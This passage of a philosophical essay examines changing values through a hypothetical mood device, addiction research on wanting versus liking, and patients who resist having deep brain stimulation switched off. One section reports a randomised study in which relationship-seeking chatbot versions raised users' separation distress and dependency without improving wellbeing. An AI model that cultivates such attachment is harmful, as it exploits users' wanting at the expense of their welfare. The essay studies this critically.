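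Strotz doubted that anyone could say whose preferences should win. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who share an estate, where the eldest always divides the year's income and knows that he will be the next to die. In practice, he suggested trusting a person's judgement when they compare dates that are all some way off, since the present Mr Smith is as well placed as anybody to weigh the Mr Smith of 1960 against the Mr Smith of 1970.

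The suggestion would help Ruth with impatience. If she gives next year only half the weight of this year, adopting is worth 1 + 2.5q to her and waiting is worth 2.5, so she will adopt if q is above 0.6. If she had decided a couple of years earlier, when both years seemed about equally distant, she would have adopted only if q was above 0.8. But Strotz's Mr Smith will reach 1970 whatever he decides, whereas the contented Ruth who doesn't miss her friends will exist only if the original Ruth adopts the device.

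In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) examines how to choose when one's values may change. He came to the question while deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change how much he valued time with friends. In one of his cases, Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. She now cares slightly more about conformity than about directing her own work, and would find police work frustrating. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

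Pettigrew proposes that a person should combine her present beliefs about the world with a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose Ruth does this, and the device would change her rating of the bad outcome from −10 to +10. If the later Ruth's values get a weight of w, the bad outcome counts as −10 + 20w, and adopting the device with no prospect of reversal is worth 1 + 10w. This beats waiting once w passes 0.4, so the later Ruth's values can justify a change that the present Ruth would hate even if they get less than half the weight.

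The calculation also gives the device a higher score for changing her judgement. If the later Ruth rated the same outcome at +40, a weight above 0.16 would be enough. Putting the two Ruths on a common scale could limit this effect, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether that is possible. A common scale would still not change the first result. A device that left her sad about her friends would score worse than one that also removed the sadness, though the friends would be gone in both cases.

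In later work on nudges, Pettigrew takes up a similar worry from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If we judge a nudge by whether the person approves of it afterwards, a nudge that changes someone's values may pass only because it changed them. His case of Deborah shows the problem more starkly. She has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. Most people would presumably tell her to wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that child, would not exchange it for any other, and will be glad she did not wait.

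These cases support judging the value of the option by values that the intervention did not produce. Those can include more than the values Ruth held on the day she agreed. Pettigrew describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his payments to charity when he retires, with no way of changing his mind. He likes the idea now, but he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. Fernando's values will change whether or not he signs, so the scheme does not produce his later values, and they have a fair claim to some weight. Ruth's values would also have changed without the device. The values she would have had by next year matter too, though they are harder to know than the ones she has now.

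The rule seems too strict for parenthood, since it would exclude parents' love for their children from the case for having them. A softer and more plausible version would give later values some weight if, as in the earlier test of endorsement, the person would have objected had things gone badly. Parents often do object, complaining about lost sleep and lost friends, and some say they regret having children.

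### If the original values are the mistaken ones

The original values may be wrong. Ruth was grieving when she set her prices, and a grieving person may undervalue cheerfulness or cling to friendships that were already over. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh could write a novel that would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards and make her wish she hadn't bothered. If the higher standards really are better, her earlier ones are a poor guide to the novel's worth. People brought up with a prejudice are in a worse position, because they may count losing it as a loss.

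This objection is a serious one, and the example can take account of it. Suppose there is a chance m that the original Ruth is mistaken about the outcome she calls bad, and that it is really worth +10. On average that outcome is then worth −10 + 20m, and adopting with no way back is worth 1 + 10m. The arithmetic is the same as when the later Ruth had a weight of w. If Ruth thought there was more than a 40 per cent chance that she was wrong, she should go ahead.

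But she needs grounds for that doubt, and approval that the device would produce in any case does not supply them. Her sister's view might reasonably raise m, and so might Ruth's memory of how she saw those friendships before her father died, or evidence that people in mourning often misjudge their friends. Ruth can consult all of these before she adopts anything, which is one more reason to think she can learn by waiting.

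She can also be more confident in some of her values than in others. Her low opinion of evening television may well be mistaken. She is much less likely to be wrong that isolation or failing health, both listed earlier as losses, would be bad for her. If the −10 represents losses like these, m is small.

Judging a change by a person's original values does not commit them to keeping those values. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail would bring this about. His wish to change is one of his present values, so it already counts in favour of seeing more of Gail. Similarly, if Ruth had long wanted to worry less about what her friends thought of her, her original values would count in favour of a device that achieved this.

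The hardest case is someone with bad values and no wish to lose them. A cruel man might regard becoming kind as a catastrophe, so the option to go back would be worth a great deal to him, though most other people would be glad if he never used it. Quasi-option value cannot settle whether to change him, because it measures only what flexibility is worth to someone with a given set of values. An argument for changing him would have to rest on the harm he does to others, and an argument against it on his right to control his own mind. Ruth's case is easier in this respect because her old values harmed nobody else.

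## Addiction: wanting more while liking less

Ruth's switch protects her only to the extent that she is likely to press it when the device is harming her. Research on why people with addictions fail to give up something that is harming them offers some idea of how that likelihood falls. For much of the twentieth century, most addiction researchers thought that people start taking a drug because it is pleasant, develop a tolerance, and then keep taking it to hold off withdrawal. But people become addicted to nicotine, which is not especially pleasant, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many people also complete a detoxification programme, get over withdrawal, and return to the drug months or years later.

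Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 1993 and defend it against three decades of criticism in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). The theory distinguishes wanting, the motivational pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, and the theory tries to explain how people with addictions can want a drug more while liking it less.

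### How wanting grows

The theory combines three findings about dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. First, repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs sensitizes the dopamine system of vulnerable people, so the same dose releases more dopamine than before. Second, this sensitization lasts for months or years after they stop using. Third, dopamine produces wanting, not liking. It follows that a vulnerable person who keeps using a drug will want it more and more, whether or not they enjoy it more.

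A sensitized system overreacts to things the person associates with the drug, rather than being overactive all the time. BBC's *The science of addiction* gives a syringe, a spoon, a party and a street corner as examples. Stress and excitement strengthen the reaction, and vividly imagining the drug can too. The setting can also suppress the reaction. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke.

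People with an addiction can want a drug more without liking it less. Some critics rejected Robinson and Berridge's theory because many users go on enjoying their drug, but the two had said in 1993 that there was little evidence of declining pleasure. They accept some blame for the confusion, since a figure in their original paper showed liking going down. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high.

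### Rats that liked sugar but would not eat

In the 1980s most researchers, including Robinson and Berridge, thought that dopamine caused pleasure. On that view, sensitization seemed irrelevant to addiction, because a sensitized user would get more pleasure from the drug and could take less of it. Berridge's experiments on taste changed their minds.

Newborn babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar faces, so researchers can judge how much a rat likes a taste without relying on how hard it works to get it. Drugs that block dopamine did not reduce the lip-licking, which suggests that dopamine does not make sweetness pleasant. Researchers then destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they showed the usual signs of liking when researchers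 put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, so their reactions to pleasant and unpleasant tastes still worked.

Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without liking it more. A taste test on rats might not tell us much about human pleasure, but studies of people have found a similar pattern. Medication that suppresses dopamine lowers people's ratings of how much they want rewards, including drugs, but not of how much they like them. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and patients who had become apathetic about food still gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes.

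In a more extreme experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever a rat came across a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. These rats kept returning to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks remained unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge think a few extreme human addictions may be like this.

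Their review defends their own theory, and some of its claims about addiction are still disputed, including how much of addiction is due to withdrawal. The evidence that dopamine affects wanting much more than liking is stronger, because it comes from both rats and people.

### Wants that people do not recognise or did not choose

People may not know what they want. Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin let cocaine users press one of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless and delivered only placebo, but they kept choosing the cocaine more often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine they called a placebo, but would not work for a real placebo.

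If asked whether they had a preference, the cocaine users would have sincerely said no. Ruth might likewise give an honest but wrong answer if an interviewer asked why she keeps the device on. The experiment does not show how often this happens outside a laboratory, or whether it happens when the stakes are higher than a few button presses.

Treatment for Parkinson's disease can create new wants. Without medication, patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs. Some Parkinson's medicines act directly on dopamine receptors, and up to 45 per cent of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek sex. Other patients develop dopamine dysregulation syndrome, in which they crave L-dopa, a standard medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, and take far more than prescribed. Some visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions.

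Early reports suggested that these patients craved L-dopa only when it was wearing off, but later studies found that the craving can continue, and even grow, just after a dose. The patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than others do. In brain scans, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they wanted it, but not with how much they liked it.

This evidence is closer to Ruth's case than the evidence on illegal drugs. These patients wanted to move more easily, and a treatment their doctors had good reason to prescribe also changed what they wanted. But many patients take the same medicines without developing such urges, and the review has no figures on how many of those affected would rather have kept the urges.

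### Did the electrodes give pleasure?

James Olds found places in the brain that rats would press a lever to stimulate, and he called them "pleasure centers". His last publication, in 1977, left open whether they had anything to do with pleasure. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a 1991 experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein. Stimulation made rats want to eat at least four times as much as usual, but they licked their lips at sugar no more than before, and some of their reactions looked more like disgust. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* also describes rats that suddenly began eating, drinking or mating when researchers stimulated their brains without making them work for it.

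The best-known human case is patient B-19, a 24-year-old man at Tulane. Researchers there hoped to change his sexual orientation, and the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave him a button that controlled the electrodes in his brain. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he pressed it some 1,500 times in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth.

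Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, doubt that B-19 enjoyed the stimulation. Heath never quoted him as saying that it felt good. It aroused him but did not bring him to orgasm, and he never treated it as a substitute for sex. It made him want more sex and more presses of the button. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the current increased the pull of whatever he was attending to, including the button. He might then have wanted to press it again without enjoying it or even expecting to. According to the BBC, Heath wondered whether B-19 was simply poor at expressing his feelings. In 1963, years before he treated B-19, Heath reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* that patients would stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

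*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to increase the current. She continued despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints the main passage of the report.

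Berridge and Kringelbach note that she described anxiety and extreme thirst alongside the erotic feelings, and they find no clear evidence of pleasure. But the doctors who treated her called it a "pleasurable response", and something can be both pleasant and distressing. There is other evidence that stimulation can feel good. HedWeb's undated article *The Orgasmic Brain* describes one of Heath's patients, a withdrawn woman who began to giggle under stimulation and told him that he must be "hitting some goody place". *Targeted brain stimulation provokes feelings of bliss* (Jarrett, 2013) describes how Swiss and French neurologists reported producing bliss with an electrode in a 23-year-old woman with epilepsy. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* describes a man of about sixty who had never cared much for music, but who loved Johnny Cash's songs and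 never tired of them while his stimulator was on. When the battery ran down, his old taste in music returned.

Other patients with electrodes in the same region, the nucleus accumbens, reported no pleasure and usually could not tell whether the current was on. When doctors switched on one man's electrode, he said he noticed no change, but he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral, and planned to go. He went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after twelve years. These are pleasant things to want, and her doctors might well have counted her wish to bowl as a sign of recovery from depression.

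Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may produce pleasure, and we probably cannot tell from old case notes what B-19 felt. His 1,500 presses show that he kept wanting to press again. They are not enough to show how happy he was or how much good the electrode did him, and Heath's report does not clearly provide other evidence of either.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Wanting and liking may diverge even without a drug or an electrode. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens to people who talk regularly to an AI that behaves like a friend. They altered the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions joked, confided in users and expressed feelings, while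 the colder ones were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the UK to one of five versions. For four weeks, participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about their own lives or about British politics.

At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, about half because participants tired of the relationship-seeking versions and the rest because they came to find the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions noticeably more helpful.

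Attachment grew over the same period. The researchers measured separation distress by asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose in every group over the month, faster the warmer the version. Participants' sense that the AI understood them fell. By the end, those who had used a warm version scored about 6 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future.

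The researchers then looked at each person's trend and found that 23.0 per cent of all participants, including those who talked to the cold versions, showed rising separation distress together with falling enjoyment. They treat this pattern as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern. Their figures imply that about 25 in every 100 people showed it with a warm version and 21 in 100 with a cold one. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and those who discussed politics with a cold one, with one extra case for every 11 people.

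This attachment did not come with better psychosocial health. The warm versions did no better than the cold ones on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general wellbeing, measured before and after the month. They lifted people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

The trial is large and randomised, but its evidence on wanting is thin. The researchers measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and a person can be sad at the end of a holiday without craving another. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers sorted participants into four groups using only the direction of each trend, so a slight fall in enjoyment counted the same as a collapse. If the warm versions made no difference, an increase in dependency as large as the one observed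 would still occur about one time in forty.

The researchers also paid participants, so attendance doesn't show who would have come back unpaid. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. This is the study's nearest equivalent to a rat pressing a lever, and on average people were not significantly more likely to do it with the warm versions than with the cold ones. People who had used the AI for a month were about twice as likely to do it as people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random.

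The sessions were short, and the model was much less capable than the leading systems of the time. More importantly, the researchers did not test whether anyone tried and failed to stop. But they showed that an AI system can increase people's demand for its company without making them measurably better off, which is concerning even if nobody was addicted.

### How far addiction resembles Ruth's case

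Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain urges that persist "often despite a sincere desire to quit". Many addicted people have this desire, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. They know the drug is harming them and would press a switch that removed the craving, but they cannot reliably act on their considered wish to quit. Ruth, by contrast, could turn the device off in a second but may never want to. Both may fail the fifth condition set out earlier, though the addicted person's failure is in practice closer to a loss of ability.

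Some theorists deny that addiction is ever compulsive, because addicted people can resist a drug when they have a good enough reason. Robinson and Berridge agree that people can resist, often many times, but point out that they may have to do so every time an urge arises. Someone with a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, has only about a 37 per cent chance of resisting a hundred in a row. Ruth would need to overcome her reluctance only once, so a moderately strong wish might be enough for her, while even a very strong one may not be enough for an addicted person.

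This advantage would disappear if the device also sensitized her wanting. After she switched it off, her mood would return to baseline within a day or so, but her wanting would stay heightened, perhaps for years. She would have to keep refusing to turn the device back on, which Portenoy's patient could not do. Nothing in Ruth's story shows that her device has this effect, and a device that raised mood without affecting dopamine might not. But the Parkinson's patients show that a treatment can have it even when its designers intended something else.

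Addicted people also have to do something to continue, such as finding money, meeting a dealer or turning a dial. Each step takes effort and gives them, or someone who loves them, a chance to notice. Ruth's device works without any effort from her, so she could keep using it for a year without craving it.

For this reason, a doctor checking for the usual warning signs of addiction would probably miss her. Ruth has no cravings, has not tried and failed to cut down, and does not collect prescriptions from several clinics. Her lost friendships and unfinished degree are the only visible signs, and she would not bring them up as problems.

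The cocaine users kept choosing something they neither enjoyed nor knew they wanted, so Ruth's continued use is weak evidence that the device is good for her, whether or not it has changed her values. Her enjoyment would be better evidence, but it would show only that she enjoys using the device. The drinkers who still liked alcohol as they came to want it more were not better off for liking it.

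People also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 per cent of those whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain go on to problematic use. Many people who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop without help by their thirties or forties. This is a reason not to assume that Ruth's chance of reversing a bad change is close to zero. Because vulnerability varies so much, an average result from several hundred users of the device, followed as the previous section suggested, could hide a minority who were doing badly. Ruth would need to know how large that minority was and, if possible, what its members had in common before they started.

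The wish to stop also gives other people a reason to step in. A relative who hid the stimulator from Portenoy's patient would have been doing what she had begged for, even if she shouted for it back an hour later. If Ruth's sister took the device away, she would have no such request to justify it, and Ruth would probably ask for it back calmly.

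## Patients who do not want their brain stimulation switched off

Doctors who use deep brain stimulation have had requests like the one Ruth would make to her sister. Some patients have asked to keep a setting that made them happy but did nothing for their illness. Others have wanted to keep the stimulation, or at least the device, even when it seemed to be harming them.

Surgeons place thin electrodes in a chosen part of the brain and run wires under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually just below the collarbone. Clinicians then adjust the voltage and other settings to suit the patient. Researchers still disagree about how the current relieves symptoms, as Pugh, Aziz and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act*.

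The effects of brain stimulation on mood can vanish within moments of switching it off. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes the first patient whom the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano treated for depression, in Toronto in 2003. When they reached the right spot, she felt a great calm and a lightness that she compared to finding the first green shoots after a long winter. The feeling disappeared as soon as they turned the electrode off.

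Washout, the time an intervention's effects take to fade after it stops, can also last hours or days. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who switched his stimulator off because its battery was losing charge. He relapsed completely within 24 hours and recovered after switching it back on. Discover reported that in a trial of stimulation for the same disorder, patients' moods improved first and their obsessions days or weeks later. When someone turned a stimulator off by accident, mood also worsened first. Ruth's device, whose effect fades within a day or so, is realistic in this respect.

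### Choosing mania over a nursing home

In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues reported on a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a small, deep brain structure that helps control movement, he entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had a wildly inflated idea of himself, had run up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood-stabilising drug did not help. Changing the stimulation settings restored his normal mood, insight and judgement, but made his Parkinson's symptoms so much worse that he could not leave his bed.

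In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of stimulation in psychiatry, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the gap between the two kinds of setting had narrowed as his disease progressed, until no setting gave him both a clear mind and a body he could use.

The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, lucid but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. His doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, so they relied on the choice he made then. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed to it, as he wished.

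With the current on, this man lost his insight and most of his ability to undo the change. Lower settings would have ended the mania but left him confined to bed, so he did not meet the fourth condition set out earlier, being able to tolerate the consequences of stopping. His motive is harder to judge. He chose the stimulated state while lucid, so his preference was not a product of the mania, which makes it better evidence than anything Ruth says with her device on. But because he could not leave his bed without stimulation, he was under great pressure to accept it. His choice also showed only what he wanted that day. If life on the ward had later become much worse than he expected, he might have been too ill to see it, and someone would have had to turn the stimulator down and ask him again.

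### Patients who asked to stay happy

Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist who pioneered stimulation for psychiatric disorders, told a Dutch newspaper in 2007 about a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her compulsions did not ease right after the operation, but at one group of settings she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked him to keep them. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and that he would turn the device off. He thought that otherwise his profession would be trading in happiness instead of relieving suffering.

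The woman had no control over the device, so her psychiatrist was the one who could undo the change or keep it. She had lost the motive to undo it simply because she was satisfied. Nothing in the account suggests that she had lost insight. She presumably knew that she still had the compulsions but minded them less.

Whether the happiness did her good depends partly on what wellbeing is. If it consists only of feeling good, the stimulation helped her. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against that view by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they also want to do things and to be in touch with reality. L. W. Sumner's theory takes a middle position, in which wellbeing depends on how satisfied a person is with her life, provided she knows the facts about it and judges by her own values. A woman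 whose compulsions still kept her from working or seeing friends might decide, on reflection, that a good mood had not improved her life much. She might also decide that if she had to be disabled, she would rather be cheerful, and it is hard to see why her doctor should overrule her.

Denys's decision has a medical weakness too. If mood improves days or weeks before obsessions do, as in the trial that Discover reported, a happy patient with unchanged compulsions may be on her way to recovery. The two teams may have stimulated different parts of the brain, so the same timing might not apply to his patient. Still, the argument that the treatment had failed would be much stronger after a couple of months than after a couple of days.

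Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German patient of the neurologist Matthis Synofzik who wanted more stimulation than he was getting. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had considerably eased his severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts, asking him each time to rate his wellbeing and his anxiety out of 10. He rated his wellbeing at about 2 and his anxiety at 8 at 1 volt, and 3 and 6 at 2 volts. At 4 volts he reported a 10 for wellbeing and no anxiety, and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him about normal on both scales and would not drain the $5,000 battery too fast.

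The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher voltage. He said he felt fine but needed to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that mood should have room to go up and down, so that good events can feel good. The man gave in and agreed to regular check-ups. He soon stopped coming, and Frank wonders whether he found a more willing doctor.

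This patient kept his insight and still wanted to undo at least one kind of harm, since he complained of anxiety at 5 volts. But anxiety is a harm he could feel. At 4 volts he noticed nothing wrong, and if that setting had made him reckless with money or careless of his friends, his ratings would not have shown it. Unlike with B-19, the record clearly shows that he enjoyed the stimulation as well as wanting it. He was in a fairly ordinary mood when he made his request, so elation can't fully explain it. He may simply have remembered how he felt at 4 volts.

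Synofzik and two colleagues wrote that doctors need not raise stimulation above therapeutic levels because a patient asks them to, since patients "don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker". Frank answered that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Her reply would be decisive if the patient's judgement were independent of the stimulation. Synofzik and his colleagues objected that nobody had shown that making people happier this way did them good, and that it was expensive, at $20,000 for the system and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care, but they did not think it inherently wrong. The cost may fall, and a trial could supply evidence of benefit, but only if it measured more than how happy people said they were.

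Respect for autonomy also gives patients a stronger claim to refuse treatment than to receive it. This makes Synofzik's refusal easier to defend than Denys's, because Synofzik declined to add something, while Denys took away an effect that his patient already had and had asked to keep.

Wanting a high to continue is probably common. For *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients. Seven had gone through a phase of hypomania, a milder form of mania, after a change of settings. It usually followed an increase in voltage and lasted about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two also found their energy and high spirits a bit too much. They still valued the phase after the elation had ended, which counts against the idea that people value such states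 only while they are in them. But a two-day high gives little idea of what a year of it would do to a job or a marriage.

### Refusing to have the device removed

One patient received stimulation for depression that other treatments had not relieved. After the operation the patient felt estranged from themselves and attempted suicide. The doctors prescribed removing the device, but the patient resisted giving consent.

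The patient seems to have kept at least some insight, because someone who feels like a stranger to themselves is still comparing the present with an earlier self. But the patient had no motive to have the device removed. The device may have weakened the patient's concern for their own safety. The patient may also have judged, quite sensibly, that removal meant another operation and perhaps a return to an illness that nothing else had helped. If so, the consequences of removal were the obstacle, and the patient might have wanted the device out if doctors had offered a better alternative. A suicide attempt after surgery also does not prove that the stimulation caused it, since severe depression can lead to suicide attempts without any device.

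Doctors in this position can turn the current off and leave the hardware in place, which is less drastic than removing it. This would still override a patient who wanted the current on, but it would avoid brain surgery on someone who had refused it, and it would let the patient change their mind.

### How often stimulation changes people

These patients are memorable partly because they are unusual, and ethicists disagree about how far to generalise from them. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues reviewed the evidence that stimulation changes people's personality, identity or autonomy. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) discusses the review's finding that only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link. This is a proportion of studies, so it doesn't measure how likely a patient is to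 change.

Gilbert and colleagues also found that none of the eight first-hand studies had a control group, so the changes might be a result of recovery. Someone whose illness suddenly lifts may find it hard to fit back into family and working life, and psychiatric symptoms that the illness had hidden may become noticeable. Researchers in two of the studies thought something like this had happened. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that much of the ethical literature rested on speculation and weak case reports, and worried that this literature might put people off a treatment that could help them.

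Pugh and colleagues agree that such changes seem to be relatively rare and that nobody has measured well how often they occur, but they doubt that control groups would settle the cause. In many patients the benefit and the personality change appear together, then disappear together when the current stops. This would happen whether the current changed the patient directly or by relieving the illness. To separate the two, researchers would need a comparison group who had improved just as much, from the same starting point, without stimulation. Few such people exist, because stimulation is usually a last resort.

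They also don't think that the cause matters most. If a patient's values have changed, the ethical question about her later decisions is much the same whatever caused the change. This seems right for Ruth. Whether her device dulled her concern for her friends directly or only by relieving her grief, she would be equally unlikely to press the switch.

Estimates of how often stimulation raises mood too far vary widely. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, put mania at about 4 per cent of patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Doctors at one centre reviewed the records of 82 patients and found that stimulation had elevated the mood of nine, or 11 per cent (in the five cases they described in detail, the episodes lasted from half an hour to six months). In de Haan's interviews the figure was seven in 18. The estimates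 cover different diseases and brain areas and include anything from full mania to two good days, so they don't really conflict. None of them shows how many patients were worse off and wanted to stay that way, which would help Ruth estimate her chance of pressing the switch.

Recent reviews show that the evidence has not grown much. Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues (2025), in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, screened 4,496 references from the previous ten years and kept 77 that dealt with the ethics of such treatments. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews and similar papers, ten were interview studies, and two had quantitative data. A search for ethical discussion was bound to find many opinion pieces, but the proportion still supports Gilbert's complaint.

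The review also describes a recurring difference between patients, who may feel liberated from severe symptoms, and their relatives, who may mourn familiar traits. A woman with severe Tourette's syndrome, for example, was glad to have a more "normal" self after stimulation reduced her symptoms, but her family worried about changes in her political and religious views. Her relatives could see a change that she might not think worth mentioning, though they may simply have disliked her new opinions.

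The most reassuring evidence comes from a second interview study by de Haan and colleagues, again of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. As Pugh and colleagues report it, some patients felt that stimulation had made them more themselves, others felt alienated from particular new habits, and one described a more general change in behaviour. The patients' fundamental values did not seem to have changed. If that is typical, most patients would still judge harms by the same values as before. But the finding rests on what patients said about themselves, and those whose values had shifted might be the least likely to notice.

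### Authenticity and capacity

The Parkinson's patient's doctors could ask him with the stimulation off because he was plainly incompetent with it on. Most of the other patients would have passed an ordinary test of capacity, the ability to make a particular decision. Such tests typically check whether a person can understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. Pugh and colleagues argue that stimulation may change how much weight a patient gives to information without impairing her understanding of it. The Mental Health Act of England and Wales, as it stood in 2018, required doctors to certify only that patients understood the nature, purpose and likely effects of surgery that destroys brain tissue. For stimulation, Pugh and colleagues wanted the fuller test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which includes weighing and using information. They also proposed asking patients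 for their reasons several times before and during treatment.

Repeated questions are the more useful half of the proposal because a patient may weigh information well but use values that the treatment has altered. Only comparing her reasons with her earlier ones would reveal this.

Some philosophers therefore ask whether a decision is authentic, meaning that it comes from values that are really the person's own. Walter Glannon treated the case of the Parkinson's patient as one about autonomy, since stimulation had taken away the man's competence to decide. Felicitas Kraemer thought his choice had more to do with authenticity than autonomy. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, finds these readings speculative and objects that Kraemer's rests on one patient's testimony. The man's choice is compatible with either reading, since he may have felt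 more himself when manic, or he may have hated the mania but hated being bedridden more.

Philosophers who do use authenticity disagree about whether a patient's approval should come before or after the change. David DeGrazia, and Jan Christoph Bublitz with Reinhard Merkel, hold that a new trait is a person's own if she identifies with it afterwards, knows how it came about and was not tricked or forced into it. On this view, Denys's patient made an autonomous request. In an earlier book, Merkel and others required approval before the change. The intervention itself may produce later approval, as with Varelius's Kelly, while a rule of prior approval would count every welcome but unexpected change as a violation. Leentjens and colleagues ask whether patients experience a change in themselves as disruptive or as liberating. The question is humane, but Ruth would answer "liberating" whether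 or not her device was harming her.

Beeker and colleagues would drop authenticity as a test of competence, in response to the argument that depression distorts patients' values so much that they cannot consent to stimulation. They point out that doctors can apply the test only after a patient has chosen, and so will be tempted to call any choice they dislike inauthentic. They add that severe illness also changes people's goals quickly and for good reasons, and that nobody can reliably separate those changes from distortions. They think stimulation is more likely to restore a depressed patient's autonomy than to threaten it, whereas Klaming and Haselager, among others, worry that patients' actions may no longer be self-governed. Two of Beeker's coauthors, Schlaepfer and Coenen, treat depression with stimulation and so have a stake in the question, but the objections to the test are good ones.

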